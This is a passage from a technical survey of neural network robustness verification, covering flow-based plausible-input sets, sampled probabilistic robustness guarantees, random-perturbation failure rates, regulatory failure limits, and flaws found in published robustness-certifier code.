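where p₀ is the latent density and J(u) is the matrix of F's rates of change at u. The determinant |det J(u)| is the factor by which F expands volume near u. Expansion lowers the density because it spreads the same probability over more space.

Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner require this factor to be the same constant k everywhere. Then p(x) > t exactly when p₀(u) > kt, so the flow maps the set of latent inputs with density above kt onto the set of images with density above t. Such sets are called upper density level sets, and UDL(q) is the one with probability q.

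If the factor varied, a latent level set would no longer match a level set of the data density. Suppose a one-dimensional flow leaves negative numbers unchanged and multiplies positive ones by 10, and the latent density is ½e^(−|u|). The latent input 0.5 has a higher density than −1. But the flow maps 0.5 to x = 5, where the data density is 0.03, and leaves −1 unchanged, where the data density is 0.18, so the order is reversed.

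The next requirement is that the latent density depends only on the size ‖u‖ and falls as the size grows. Every latent level set is then a ball around the origin, and

UDL(q) = all F(u) with ‖u‖ < r(q),

where r(q) is the size that a share q of latent inputs stay below. One passage of the paper gives the share of the data inside UDL(q) as 1 − q, but by the paper's own definition it is q.

The shape of the ball depends on how one measures size. With the usual normal distribution, size is straight-line distance and the ball is round, so describing it takes squares, which most verifiers can't handle. If size is instead the largest absolute value among the latent inputs (the ℓ∞ norm), the ball is a box. If it is the sum of the absolute values (the ℓ1 norm), the ball is a diamond with flat sides. With n latent inputs and one helper variable sᵢ for each, the diamond is

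−sᵢ ≤ uᵢ ≤ sᵢ for every i, and s₁ + … + s_n ≤ r(q).

For an image with 784 pixels, that makes 1,569 linear inequalities. (They include the surface of the diamond, which has probability zero.)

A two-dimensional flow shows how the parts fit together:

x₁ = u₁, x₂ = u₂ + max(0, u₁).

This moves each vertical line of points up by a fixed amount, so it changes shapes but not areas, and k = 1. Running it backwards only requires subtracting max(0, x₁) from x₂. If the latent density is ¼e^(−|u₁| − |u₂|), then r(0.9) is about 3.89, so

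UDL(0.9) = all (x₁, x₂) with |x₁| + |x₂ − max(0, x₁)| < 3.89.

The point (3, 3) belongs to the set because it comes from the latent input (3, 0), whose size is 3. The point (3, −1) does not belong because it comes from (3, −4), whose size is 7.

VeriFlow stacks many steps of this kind, called additive coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the numbers unchanged and adds to the others the output of a ReLU network applied to the unchanged ones. Subtracting the same output inverts the layer, however complicated the network is. Between these layers, VeriFlow mixes the numbers with invertible weighted sums. The whole flow is piecewise affine (a weighted sum plus a constant within each piece), like a ReLU network, so verifiers for ReLU networks can work with it directly.

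Many popular flows lack a constant factor. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) points out that three well-known anomaly-detection flows use layers that multiply as well as add. Giving these flows a constant factor required replacing those layers with additive ones.

The resulting robustness property is

for all u in the latent ball of radius r(q) and all x′ with ‖F(u) − x′‖ ≤ ε, class(f(F(u))) = class(f(x′)).

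Only the first input has to be plausible.

### What the VeriFlow experiments established

Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a flow on images of the digit 0 and combined it with a two-layer classifier that was 91% accurate. With ε = 0.001, the verifier Marabou proved the property in 3.7 seconds. Checking about 170 images one at a time with Marabou, or about 160 with α,β-CROWN, took as long. The test set contains about 1,000 zeros, so the researchers suggest that one proof with the flow could be faster than checking 20% of the test cases individually.

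However, the proof did not cover UDL(q). The authors report that the verification tool behaved erratically when one query included several networks, so they replaced the diamond with a small box that contains less than 1% of the intended set. They acknowledge that the running times may be optimistic. If "less than 1%" refers to probability, the box would contain fewer than 10 of the 1,000 test zeros, and the proof would replace fewer than 10 single checks rather than 160.

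The tolerance of 0.001 was also tiny. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level scale. With ε = 0.1, the verifier found a violation.

The longer version of *VeriFlow* tests how the method scales on 10-by-10 images by enlarging the latent region step by step. Marabou eventually reached its 200-second limit on a region that ERAN, a tool based on approximate bounds, handled in 20 milliseconds. The test covered only part of UDL(0.01).

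Abu Zaid and colleagues also tested how well the flow had learned the data by running it backwards on real digits and comparing the resulting latent inputs with the intended latent distribution. For the digit 0, the share of latent inputs below any given size differed from the intended share by at most 3.75 percentage points, a gap that chance could explain. Some of the other digits did not fully pass this test.

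The directions did not match. In a correct fit, each of the 784 latent inputs would be positive as often as negative, but only about half passed that test. The latent inputs also clearly failed a test of whether they were spread evenly over all directions. Real digits therefore occupy only some parts of the diamond, and the other parts probably produce unrealistic images.

The authors conclude that the learned sets contain the true ones "very well" but probably also contain some unrealistic images. The second claim is well supported. The test doesn't fully support the first, because it shows that a learned set contains about the right share of real digits, but not that these are the most typical ones.

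### Implausible corners of a plausible set

Solvers also tend to pick extreme points when searching the latent set. The longer version of *VeriFlow* reports that images generated from these points were often unrealistic, even when the set was meant to contain only the most typical 1%.

The reason is the shape of the diamond, whose corners are far from typical samples. Suppose there are 100 latent inputs, each with density ½e^(−|uᵢ|). The sum of their absolute values is usually near 100, and the diamond for UDL(0.01) has a radius of about 78. At one of its corners, one latent input is about 78 and the others are 0. In a typical sample, the largest absolute value is only about 5. The corner is in the "most typical 1%" as defined, but the flow was not trained on anything like it.

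Abu Zaid and colleagues therefore tried a latent distribution with more of its probability close to the origin, in which the logarithm of the size follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. For UDL(0.01), this reduces the corner from about 15 times the largest value in a typical sample to about 6 times. But for UDL(0.99), it increases the corner from about 24 times to about 62 times. A useful guarantee has to cover most of the data, so the change may make the problem worse where it matters most. Abu Zaid and colleagues describe calibrating these sets as a challenge that has received too little attention.

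### When the generator is wrong

A proof that uses a generator applies to real inputs only if the generator can produce them. The verifier doesn't check whether it can, and the generator is itself an unverified neural network.

A generative model can produce unrealistic inputs or omit real ones. If it produces unrealistic inputs, a proof is still valid but may be harder to get, and a counterexample may be useless. If it omits real inputs, every counterexample may be realistic, but a proof does not cover the omitted inputs. Toledo and colleagues therefore note that the right kind of model depends on the task. They describe VAEs as usually covering the data well but producing blurry images. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by trying to fool a second network, produce sharper images but omit more of the data. VAEs are the better choice for a proof because coverage matters more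 than sharpness.

Their test on a drone controller shows how much this choice can matter. They searched for violations of ten properties, five times each. Without a generator, all 50 searches found a violation. With a VAE, 28 did, covering six of the properties, and with a GAN, nine did, covering two. Someone who used only the GAN would have found no violations of the other eight properties, and the experiment can't show how many of the missed violations involve images that a real drone could encounter.

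*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator, but argues that failures are informative because a person can look at a counterexample, judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, and improve it. This works when the generator produces unrealistic images, but not when it omits realistic ones, because an omission leaves no counterexample to look at. For example, if the training images include no 7 with a bar through it, the generator never produces one, and the proof succeeds even if the classifier misreads such a 7. Xie and colleagues recommend training the second network on different data, preferably with a different design, which makes such shared gaps less likely.

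Verifiers can also check some properties of the generator. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generator draws the view from a car, with another vehicle at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate agrees with the requested distance. The check covers only small ranges of the five latent inputs and relies on the second network's estimate. It can catch a vehicle drawn at the wrong distance, but it can't detect that the generator never draws some kinds of vehicle.

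VeriFlow's main safeguard is recalibration. If the sizes of the latent inputs don't quite match the intended distribution, the user can adjust the radius until the set contains a share q of a separate collection of real images. A successful proof then covers those images and infinitely many variants, so it is stronger than testing the images one by one. Recalibration corrects the set's size but not its shape, so the set may still leave out a small group unless the user also measures the share for each group.

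### Two classes in one connected set

The latent sets in these methods are usually a single box or ball, and generators are usually continuous, so a small enough change in u makes only a small change in G(u). The impossibility result for plain global robustness therefore applies here too.

The generator G maps the straight line from a to b to a continuous path of images. If the classifier gives G(a) and G(b) different classes, the class must change somewhere along that path. Even the weakest specification, which compares only plausible inputs with each other, therefore fails for every ε.

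Strict robustness can hold on such a set only if the classifier gives every image in it the same class. VeriFlow's proof in effect shows that the classifier does so on a small box of zeros. If the flow had been trained on all ten digits instead of one, strict robustness would have failed for any useful classifier.

The generator may cause the violation. In an earlier example, a classifier predicts A when x is at least 0 and B otherwise, and real data lie only between −3 and −2 and between 2 and 3. Suppose u is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and a continuous generator maps values of u up to −0.01 to the lower group and values from 0.01 upwards to the upper group. The generator has to cross the gap between the groups, so 1% of its output lies between −2 and 2, where there are no real data. This output includes 0, where the predicted class changes. Someone drawing random samples might dismiss 1%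 as noise, but a verifier can find the violation however small that share is.

*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) proves a general version of this. Suppose the data lie on several separate pieces, far enough apart compared with the noise, and the latent distribution is a mixture of fewer normal distributions than there are pieces. Then any continuous generator, however well trained, assigns a density above a certain threshold to some point where the true density is below that threshold.

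In the one-dimensional example, a density threshold could remove the bridge. The generator spreads 1% of its output over the bridge's length of 4, so the density there is 0.0025, compared with about 0.5 where the real data lie. Keeping only points with a density above 0.1 leaves two separate pieces, and the classifier is robust on them for every ε below 4.

VeriFlow cannot use this solution. Its level sets are always the image of a single ball, so they are connected for every q. The constant volume factor, which makes the sets easy to describe, also prevents them from splitting. In one dimension, it even forces the flow to have a constant slope, so a flow that maps the interval from −1 to 1 onto the interval from −3 to 3 would put two-thirds of its output on the bridge. In higher dimensions, a flow can narrow the bridge but can't remove it.

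### Separating the classes

The simplest remedy is to use a separate generator G_c for each class c, as Fijalkow and Gupta did. The specification requires the classifier to assign class c to every image within ε of an output of G_c. This is stronger than robustness because it also requires the class to be correct. With separate generators, no path has to lead from one class to another.

Jang and colleagues tested a similar idea on three two-dimensional shapes, such as a pair of interlocking crescents. They moved points off the shapes by 0.2 and used a flow to pull them back. Giving each class its own part of the latent distribution reduced the average error by 71% to 77%. Some of the gain came from starting the search on each piece separately, which kept it from getting stuck on the wrong one.

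Using a separate generator for each class works only if the classes are separate. If an output of one generator is within 2ε of an output of another, robustness would require the point halfway between them to have both classes. Real classes may not be separate. For example, some handwritten 4s look like 9s, and the classes of loan applicants meet at the decision boundary. A single class can also have several pieces, such as 7s with and without a bar. The generator then also produces images between the pieces, which is harmless if the classifier labels them all as 7s.

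Another option is to divide the latent set into separate boxes, as *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) does. An existing verifier can check each box, and the probability of each box is easy to calculate when the latent inputs follow normal distributions. For a classifier, one could leave out the latent inputs that produce the bridge. This would also leave out any real inputs near the decision boundary, so one would have to report the total probability of the boxes with the result.

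A two-sided confidence threshold leaves the latent set intact. The bridge then causes no problem as long as the classifier has low confidence in the middle of it, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. The VeriFlow experiments do not test this combination.

Categorical features in tables cause a related problem for fairness. A single flow trained on both women and men would have to connect them through records with a value for sex between the two. One could train a separate flow for each combination of categories, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Exact fairness, unlike plain robustness, could then hold within each flow's set even if the decision boundary runs through it. If both the original and the changed record must be plausible, the query needs a second flow for the changed one. A record that lists a man as a "wife" would then be excluded from the comparison, because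 there would be no such records to train a flow on.

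## Guarantees for almost all inputs drawn from a distribution

A proof that uses a generator still has to cover every input in a set, so a single violation defeats it, even at a very unlikely input. Another approach is to ask how likely a random input from a distribution D is to have a violation nearby. If D is the distribution of real inputs, images of static contribute almost nothing to this probability.

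A guarantee of this kind has the form

P(f is not locally robust at X for distance ρ) < η, for X drawn from D.

Only X is drawn from D, so off-manifold inputs still matter if they lie close to real ones. In the loan example with an unused third feature, a local check also covers small positive values of that feature, so the leftover weight of −3 reduces the safe distance for the applicant at (0.60, 0.35) from 0.125 to about 0.091. The violation between the values 0.3 and 0.4 no longer counts for small ρ, because no real applicant is close to it.

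Exact fairness is the easiest case because checking a record doesn't need a verifier. We can find out whether the record has a violation by running the network on it with each value of the sensitive attribute. If 10,000 random records from D contain no violation, we can be 99% confident that fewer than about 0.05% of records in D have one. This is a percentage of people, whereas FairQuant reports a percentage of the input space's volume.

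Robustness is harder because each local check is expensive, and because users want an answer for many distances and confidence thresholds at once.

### Radius and confidence as coordinates

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the one-sided confidence threshold of Athavale and colleagues. For each input, the method computes the network's confidence and the robustness radius, which is the distance to the nearest input with a different class. Each input, whatever its dimension, then becomes a point (confidence, radius) in a plane. The two loan applicants from the start become (0.73, 0.125) and (0.55, 0.025).

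On a plot with confidence on the horizontal axis and radius on the vertical axis, any inputs that violate the property for a distance ρ and a threshold κ lie in the region to the right of κ and below ρ. Blohm and colleagues bound the probability that an input from D lands in this region, rather than trying to prove that the region is empty.

To do this, they draw a large sample from D and compute both coordinates for each input. If the sample is large enough, it very probably has at least one point in every corner region with probability ε or more. (Here ε is a probability, not a distance.) A corner region without a sampled point therefore very probably has a probability below ε.

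This holds for all corner regions at once, so a user can choose κ after seeing the sample. The guaranteed ρ is then the smallest radius among the sampled inputs with confidence at least κ.

A region can also have a low probability because hardly any input reaches κ, which would make the guarantee vacuous. Blohm and colleagues therefore use the same sample to find a threshold, κ_max, that at least a share p_min of inputs reach. For every κ up to κ_max,

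P(radius < ρ | confidence ≥ κ) < ε / p_min.

The whole statement is true with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for an unlucky sample.

### How large the sample has to be

The required sample size s is the smallest number that satisfies

s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) × (ln(2/δ) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))).

The factor 2 in front of ln(2s) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the corner regions, which measures how flexible a family of shapes is. The dimension is 2 because corner regions can divide some sets of two points in every possible way, but no set of three. The number of pixels, the number of classes and the design of the network don't appear in the formula, but they still affect how long each local check takes.

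With ε = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 989,534 inputs. If p_min = 0.01, the resulting bound is that fewer than 1% of inputs with a confidence of at least κ have a radius below ρ.

If a single κ and ρ were fixed in advance, about 53,000 inputs without a violation would be enough to bound that one region's probability by ε with the same reliability. Being able to choose them afterwards requires about 19 times as many inputs.

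### What the experiments tested

Blohm and colleagues trained 40 networks on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs and ran their procedure 230 times. They checked whether the guarantees held on 10,000 unseen test images. For the local checks, they used either projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that alters an image in many small steps until the class changes, or the verifier auto_LiRPA.

| Local check | Largest network | Sampled images per run | Bound (ε / p_min) | Runs consistent with the guarantee |
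|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 9.5 million parameters | 989,534 | 1% | 133 of 150 |
| auto_LiRPA | 1.7 million parameters | 31,635 | 5% | 78 of 80 |

These networks are far larger than any for which exact verifiers have proved robustness over a whole input box. On one desktop computer, a run on the largest network took about 39 minutes if the network had been trained normally and about five hours if it had been trained adversarially.

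The runs with PGD provide weaker evidence than proofs. If the attack changes the class at a distance of 0.05, the true radius is at most 0.05, but a better attack might succeed at 0.02. The sampled radii are therefore only upper bounds, and the guarantee is only that, for most confident inputs, this version of PGD will not find a change of class at a distance smaller than ρ. auto_LiRPA reports a distance within which it has proved that the class stays the same, so it may underestimate the true radius but does not overestimate it.

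Of the 230 runs, 211 were consistent with the guarantee and 19 were not. With δ = 0.01, about two failures would be normal. Blohm and colleagues trace most of the failures to particular splits of the data. Without those splits, they count 5 failures in 180 runs, or 2.8%, which they consider close to the intended 1%. However, they identified the bad splits only after seeing the results.

The test is also too small to check the strictest guarantees well. Near κ_max, only about 130 of the 10,000 test images (about 1.3%) have high enough confidence. Two violations among them are enough to exceed the 1% bound, so some apparent failures may be due to chance. For the same reason, a run without violations is only weak evidence that the bound is correct.

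### When the sample comes from another distribution

The theorem requires independent draws from D, but a developer rarely has a million fresh images. Blohm and colleagues took the fifth of the training set that wasn't used to train each network, about 10,000 photographs or 12,000 digits. They sampled noisy copies of these images, so the samples come from a different distribution, D′.

They also prove a bound for this situation. Let Λ be the total variation distance between D and D′, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event. If the sample from D′ has no point in the corner region, then under D

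P(radius < ρ | confidence ≥ κ) < (ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ).

The table shows this bound for the settings of both kinds of run.

| Λ | PGD settings: ε = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 | auto_LiRPA settings: ε = 0.0025, p_min = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.005 | 1.02 (empty) | 0.17 |
| 0.02 | no bound | 0.75 |

With the PGD settings, the guarantee is empty at Λ = 0.005, because the bound is at least 1 and a probability can never exceed 1. A shift this large occurs if one real input in 200 comes from a source missing from the sample, such as a new type of camera. The PGD settings look stricter, but they are more sensitive to such shifts because they allow confident inputs to be as rare as 1%, and a shift of half a percentage point could account for half of those. Even at Λ = 0.001, the auto_LiRPA settings give a better bound, from a sample about 31 times smaller.

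For the noisy copies, Λ is close to 1 if we compare the images themselves. The brightness values in the original files are multiples of 1/255, while those in the noisy copies almost never are, so a simple test can tell them apart. The theorem then gives no guarantee for clean images. But the proof only needs the distance between the two distributions after each image has been mapped to a point in the plane. That distance may be much smaller, but Blohm and colleagues don't estimate it. They acknowledge that the approximation may weaken their guarantees.

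Using only the original photographs would avoid the noise, but with 10,000 independent images, the smallest ε the sample-size formula allows is about 0.007. At p_min = 0.01, the bound would then be about 72%.

Even without added noise, Λ is hard to estimate because, as Brau and colleagues point out, the true D can be accessed only through a finite test set.

### The distribution of radii

Blohm and colleagues' guarantee depends on the most fragile sampled input above each threshold. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues look at all the radii instead. For each correctly classified image, they use a complete verifier to find the largest tested radius within which every change provably leaves the class correct. They call the collection of these radii a robustness distribution.

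This shows differences that a single percentage doesn't show. For example, two networks may both be robust to changes of 0.02 on 90% of images, but on most images one is robust only to changes just over 0.02 and the other to changes of up to 0.10.

Bosman and colleagues studied 12 digit classifiers on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. For 11 of the networks, the radii were compatible with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The radii for training and test images did not differ significantly. An image that was fragile in one network was usually fragile in the others too.

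The fitted curve can't reliably show how often a radius is extremely small. With 100 images, the statistical test can detect only gaps of roughly ten percentage points or more between the curve and the data, so it can't confirm a failure rate of one in 10,000. Most of the adversarially trained networks also did not follow the log-normal pattern. Complete verification further limits the method because each query could take up to an hour. Bosman and colleagues found that getting dependable distributions for CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs took too much computation.

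### Random changes instead of the worst change

A radius depends on the worst possible change to an input. Some methods instead measure how often a random change causes a failure, which requires only repeated runs of the network. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a score depends equally on 784 pixels, and each pixel can change by up to a fixed amount. The worst combination of changes then moves the score about 48 times as far as a typical random combination, in which most changes cancel out. If the worst combination moves the score six times as far as needed to overturn a prediction, fewer than one in 10¹⁵ random combinations will overturn it.

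Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, measured failure rates this small. They draw inputs from a probabilistic program, which builds each input through a series of random choices, instead of sampling the input space uniformly. Experts design the structure of these choices, and training examples determine the probabilities. The program in their experiments generates handwritten characters in 50 classes.

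For each character, Li and colleagues estimate the share of small random changes that alter the predicted class. They summarise the results in a cumulative robustness curve:

R(t) = P(at most a share t of random changes alter the class of X), for X drawn from the program.

Ordinary sampling can't measure a share as small as 10⁻¹⁵, so Li and colleagues use multi-level splitting. The method starts with a set of random changes to an input, keeps the tenth that come closest to altering the class, generates new variations of those, and repeats. If changes that alter the class first become common after 15 rounds, their share of all changes is about 10⁻¹⁵. Li and colleagues ran this on 60 characters and used a fitted line to predict the shares for 740 more.

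The share of characters for which at most a fraction t of changes were harmful was 95.0% at t = 10⁻⁵, 86.4% at 10⁻¹⁰ and 73.5% at 10⁻¹⁵. So for about a fifth of the characters, harmful changes exist but make up less than one in 100,000 of all changes. Testing each character with a few thousand random changes would usually miss them. At most about 73.5% of the characters can be robust to the worst change. Li and colleagues argue that very small failure rates are tolerable because defences that add random noise to the input can then weaken an attack, but this helps only if the deployed system includes such a defence.

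Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, average over both the inputs and the changes. Their "tower robustness" is the probability that the network correctly classifies a random neighbour of a random input. For each test image, they sample neighbours and use an exact statistical test, with error rate a, to decide whether the network misclassifies at most a share k of all neighbours. If a share p of the images passes, their lower bound on tower robustness is

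(1 − k)(p − a) / (1 + a).

With the default of 0.1 for both k and a, a network that passes on every image gets a bound of only 73.6%, partly because of a sign error in the derivation. The denominator should be 1 − a, which would raise the bound to 90%. The printed bound is still valid. Smaller values of k and a also raise it, and the best CIFAR-10 network reached 90.6%. These figures are estimates of a bound, because the formula doesn't account for random variation in which images are in the test set.

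*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) calculates a separate average for each class. It starts from the bounded-score property of Katz and colleagues and estimates how often a random change keeps a class's score within a set tolerance. For each image, it uses the method from *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), which makes random changes, records the highest confidence in a wrong class each time, and fits a normal distribution to these values. The tail of that distribution gives the chance of a failure, even if none occurred in the sample.

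On a CIFAR-10 network, with 100 images per class, the scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. Levy and colleagues conclude that aeroplanes are significantly more robust than the other classes, but they allow an error of five percentage points, more than ten times the gap between the highest and lowest scores. All the aeroplane images also showed the same model, the Airbus A320-200.

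The error calculation is optimistic too. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its true value when the individual values lie in a known range. Levy and colleagues estimated that range from the spread of the data. The only range known for certain is 0 to 1, and with that range the inequality can't guarantee that an average over 100 images is within five points of the true value.

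| Method | Where the inputs come from | Changes to each input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blohm and colleagues | Noisy copies of held-out images | Worst one found by an attack, or proof that none exists | Bound on the share of confident inputs with a small radius |
| Bosman and colleagues | Training and test images | Proof that none exists | Distribution of radii |
| Li and colleagues | Probabilistic program | Random | Share of inputs below each failure rate |
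| Mu and Lim | Test images | Random | Average accuracy after a change |
| Levy and colleagues | Sampled images of each class | Random | Average stability of each class |

### A failure rate set by regulators

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose RoMA and gRoMA as tools for regulation. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe enough without defining "safe enough" numerically. In their scheme, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of changes that a system must withstand. The developer then tests the system against both. This makes the value judgement public and keeps it separate from the measurement. The test doesn't require access to the network's internals.

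Their main example is an automatic emergency brake with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, borrowed from aviation. They describe the procedure but report no measurements, and it would probably be very hard to carry out. To estimate a failure rate to within 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images per second. A test with no failures could be much shorter, but would still need about 4.6 billion independent, realistic inputs. The limit is also per hour, while the test measures failures per image. A camera that takes ten images per second takes 36,000 per hour, so the limit per image would have to be far lower.

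RoMA avoids such huge samples by fitting a normal distribution, but this assumes that the curve is accurate where there are no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow region of failures and wrongly certify an unsafe system. To support RoMA, they cite a comparison on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, in which its estimates were within 1% of exact counts. This accuracy is reassuring when the limit is 5%, but not when it is 10⁻⁹.

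### Attackers do not sample from D

The main objection to all these guarantees is that an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Levy and Perl limit their certificate to accidental failures, explicitly excluding malicious attacks and inputs from outside the tested domain. The other methods that use random changes have the same limitation, because an attacker looks for a harmful change even if only one in 10¹⁵ is harmful.

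Worst-case radii address part of the objection. Suppose an attacker chooses a sticker to put on a road sign, but the sign itself is an ordinary one drawn from D. If the radius at that sign is at least ρ, no alteration smaller than ρ changes the predicted class, however much the attacker knows about the network. The probability in the guarantee then concerns only whether the sign has a radius below ρ.

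This answer fails if the attacker can also choose the starting image. If 1% of confident inputs are fragile, an attacker who tries 69 of them at random has an even chance of finding a fragile one. With a copy of the network, the attacker can search in private and submit only the successful image. An attacker who designs an input from scratch doesn't need an image from D.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, state this condition explicitly. They start from randomised smoothing, which certifies an image by running the network on thousands of noisy copies. They replace most of these runs with a faster check, calibrated on a few hundred unlabelled images. They guarantee that, on average, an attacker can change the prediction and still get the new one approved for at most 5% of future inputs. This holds even for the worst change within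 the radius, provided the attacker does not influence which clean inputs arrive.

On ImageNet photographs, the faster check approved 56% of images at a radius of 0.14 using 51 runs of the network per image, while the full method approved 70% using 2,000. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%, well within the limit.

The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. At a radius of 0.5, the check approved only 29% of images, so the guarantee would allow about one in six approvals to be false, although the measured rate was much lower. The limit is also an average over the whole distribution, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the risk can exceed 5% in rare classes and in some regions of the input space. They also warn that the calibration has to be repeated when the clean inputs change.

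## What a certificate covers in practice

A certificate covers only the exact statement that the verifier proved, and a slightly different statement may be false. For example, Athavale and colleagues proved a two-sided robustness property for HAR, the network that recognises a person's activity from 561 sensor readings, and the meaning of that property depends on seven choices.

| Choice | In the HAR certificate |
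|---|---|
| Input set | All combinations of 561 numbers between −1 and 1 |
| Similarity relation | No number differs by more than 0.01 between the two inputs |
| Output condition | The two inputs get the same class |
| Threshold | The condition applies only if both confidences are above 0.9 |
| Network version | One particular set of weights, with 500 ReLUs |
| Arithmetic | Exact real numbers |
| Preprocessing | The inputs are already scaled, and the proof does not cover the scaling |

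If two inputs in the box differ by at most 0.01 in every reading, this network never confidently assigns them different activities. The claim is false at a confidence threshold of 0.6 and unproven at 0.7 and 0.8, so someone who accepts answers with 80% confidence has no guarantee.

The certificate is useful in practice if the software ignores every answer with a confidence of 0.9 or less. The accepted answer then cannot switch from "walking" to "standing" without an ignored answer in between, as long as consecutive inputs differ by at most 0.01 in every reading.

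However, the certificate doesn't establish that "walking" is correct. It also doesn't cover changes larger than 0.01, which is 1/200 of each reading's range. Wearing the sensor slightly differently might change the readings by more than that. The certificate also doesn't show how often real readings exceed the threshold, and Athavale and colleagues don't report this.

The two-sided condition is also limited because a user sees only the received input, which noise or an attacker may already have altered. Suppose the network confidently labels this input "walking". The certificate guarantees that the network would not confidently give the original input a different label, but the network could still label the original "standing" with a confidence of 0.85. The one-sided property would exclude this, but for changes of up to 0.01 its proof holds only at a threshold of 0.99.

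### When the certifying program is wrong

Code based on a correct theorem can still be wrong. Leino and colleagues proved that their abstention rule makes a classifier globally robust. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the published code for that rule.

The first flaw made the code compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small for networks with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. The two changes cancel out, so the classifier was no more robust than before. But the code now counted 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust to changes of up to 1.58 in Euclidean distance. The network that Leino and colleagues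 had trained specially for this distance reached only 62.8%. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the images certified for the altered classifier.

Anyone who downloads a network and uses the code to check its advertised robustness may get a false result, because whoever supplied the network could have chosen the weights to produce one.

The second flaw made the code certify any input for which all classes have the same score. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, so even a tiny change can alter its predicted class. An attacker with access to the weights could search for an input that gives every class a score of zero, and the code would certify it for any distance. The third flaw was that rounding turned the Lipschitz constants of networks with extremely small weights into 0.

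The method itself could also make the certified distance too large, because an estimate it relied on could be too low. The rule needs an upper bound on each layer's spectral norm, which is the most that the layer's weights can stretch a vector. The code estimated this norm by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the weights to a vector and measures how much it stretches. No vector stretches by more than the maximum, so the estimate approaches the true value from below.

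Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration instead. It multiplies the weight matrix by its transpose, which squares the spectral norm, then repeats this on the result. At each step, the square root of the sum of the squared entries is an upper bound on the current norm, and undoing the squaring turns it into an upper bound on the original norm. For a layer that doubles one input and leaves another unchanged, the true norm is 2. Starting from the vector (1, 1), power iteration gives 1.58, 1.84 and 1.96, while Gram iteration gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

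They wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding. For a digit classifier trained for robustness, the new certifier certified 95.74% of test images at a distance of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original code. The flaws therefore made little difference for a network that nobody had manipulated. The main drawback was the time needed to compute the Lipschitz bounds, which took 19 hours for a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. That computation is done once, and each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds.

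If two verifiers share code, their agreement is weak evidence that a result is correct. When Zhou and colleagues tested verifiers on networks with hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks. Both relied on a library that handled one kind of layer incorrectly, and its developers have since fixed the error.

The HAR certificate also depends on unverified code, both in TwoSafe and in the commercial solver it calls.

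### Certificates that allow for rounding

Even the Dafny certifier assumes the network computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round the result of almost every operation. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether this rounding makes the certifier's certificates false.

Murray found false certificates for the three image classifiers that Tobler and colleagues used, but only for distances of about 0.000002 or less. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found none at the usual distances.

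The result changed when Murray altered the weights of the digit classifier. He added 1,000,000 to the input of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. With exact arithmetic, this makes almost no difference. But a computer using 32-bit numbers can only represent values near 1,000,000 in steps of 0.0625. If it adds 0.03 to 1,000,000 and then subtracts 1,000,000, it gets 0.

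The altered classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the Dafny certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3. Murray found that 24 of these certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for the clothing classifier (2.5% of those issued) and at least 370 for the CIFAR-10 classifier (7.9%).

A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore requires a larger margin between the winning score and each rival:

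margin > L × ε + E_centre + E_ball.

Here L bounds how fast the margin can change under exact arithmetic, E_centre bounds the effect of rounding at the input itself, and E_ball bounds that effect at every other input within ε. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the computer to represent. It rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and issued no certificates for the altered classifiers.

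The table shows the penalty for ordinary networks that use 32-bit numbers. The bounds in the last column are tighter because they also use measurements from a more precise run of the network.

| Network's task | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
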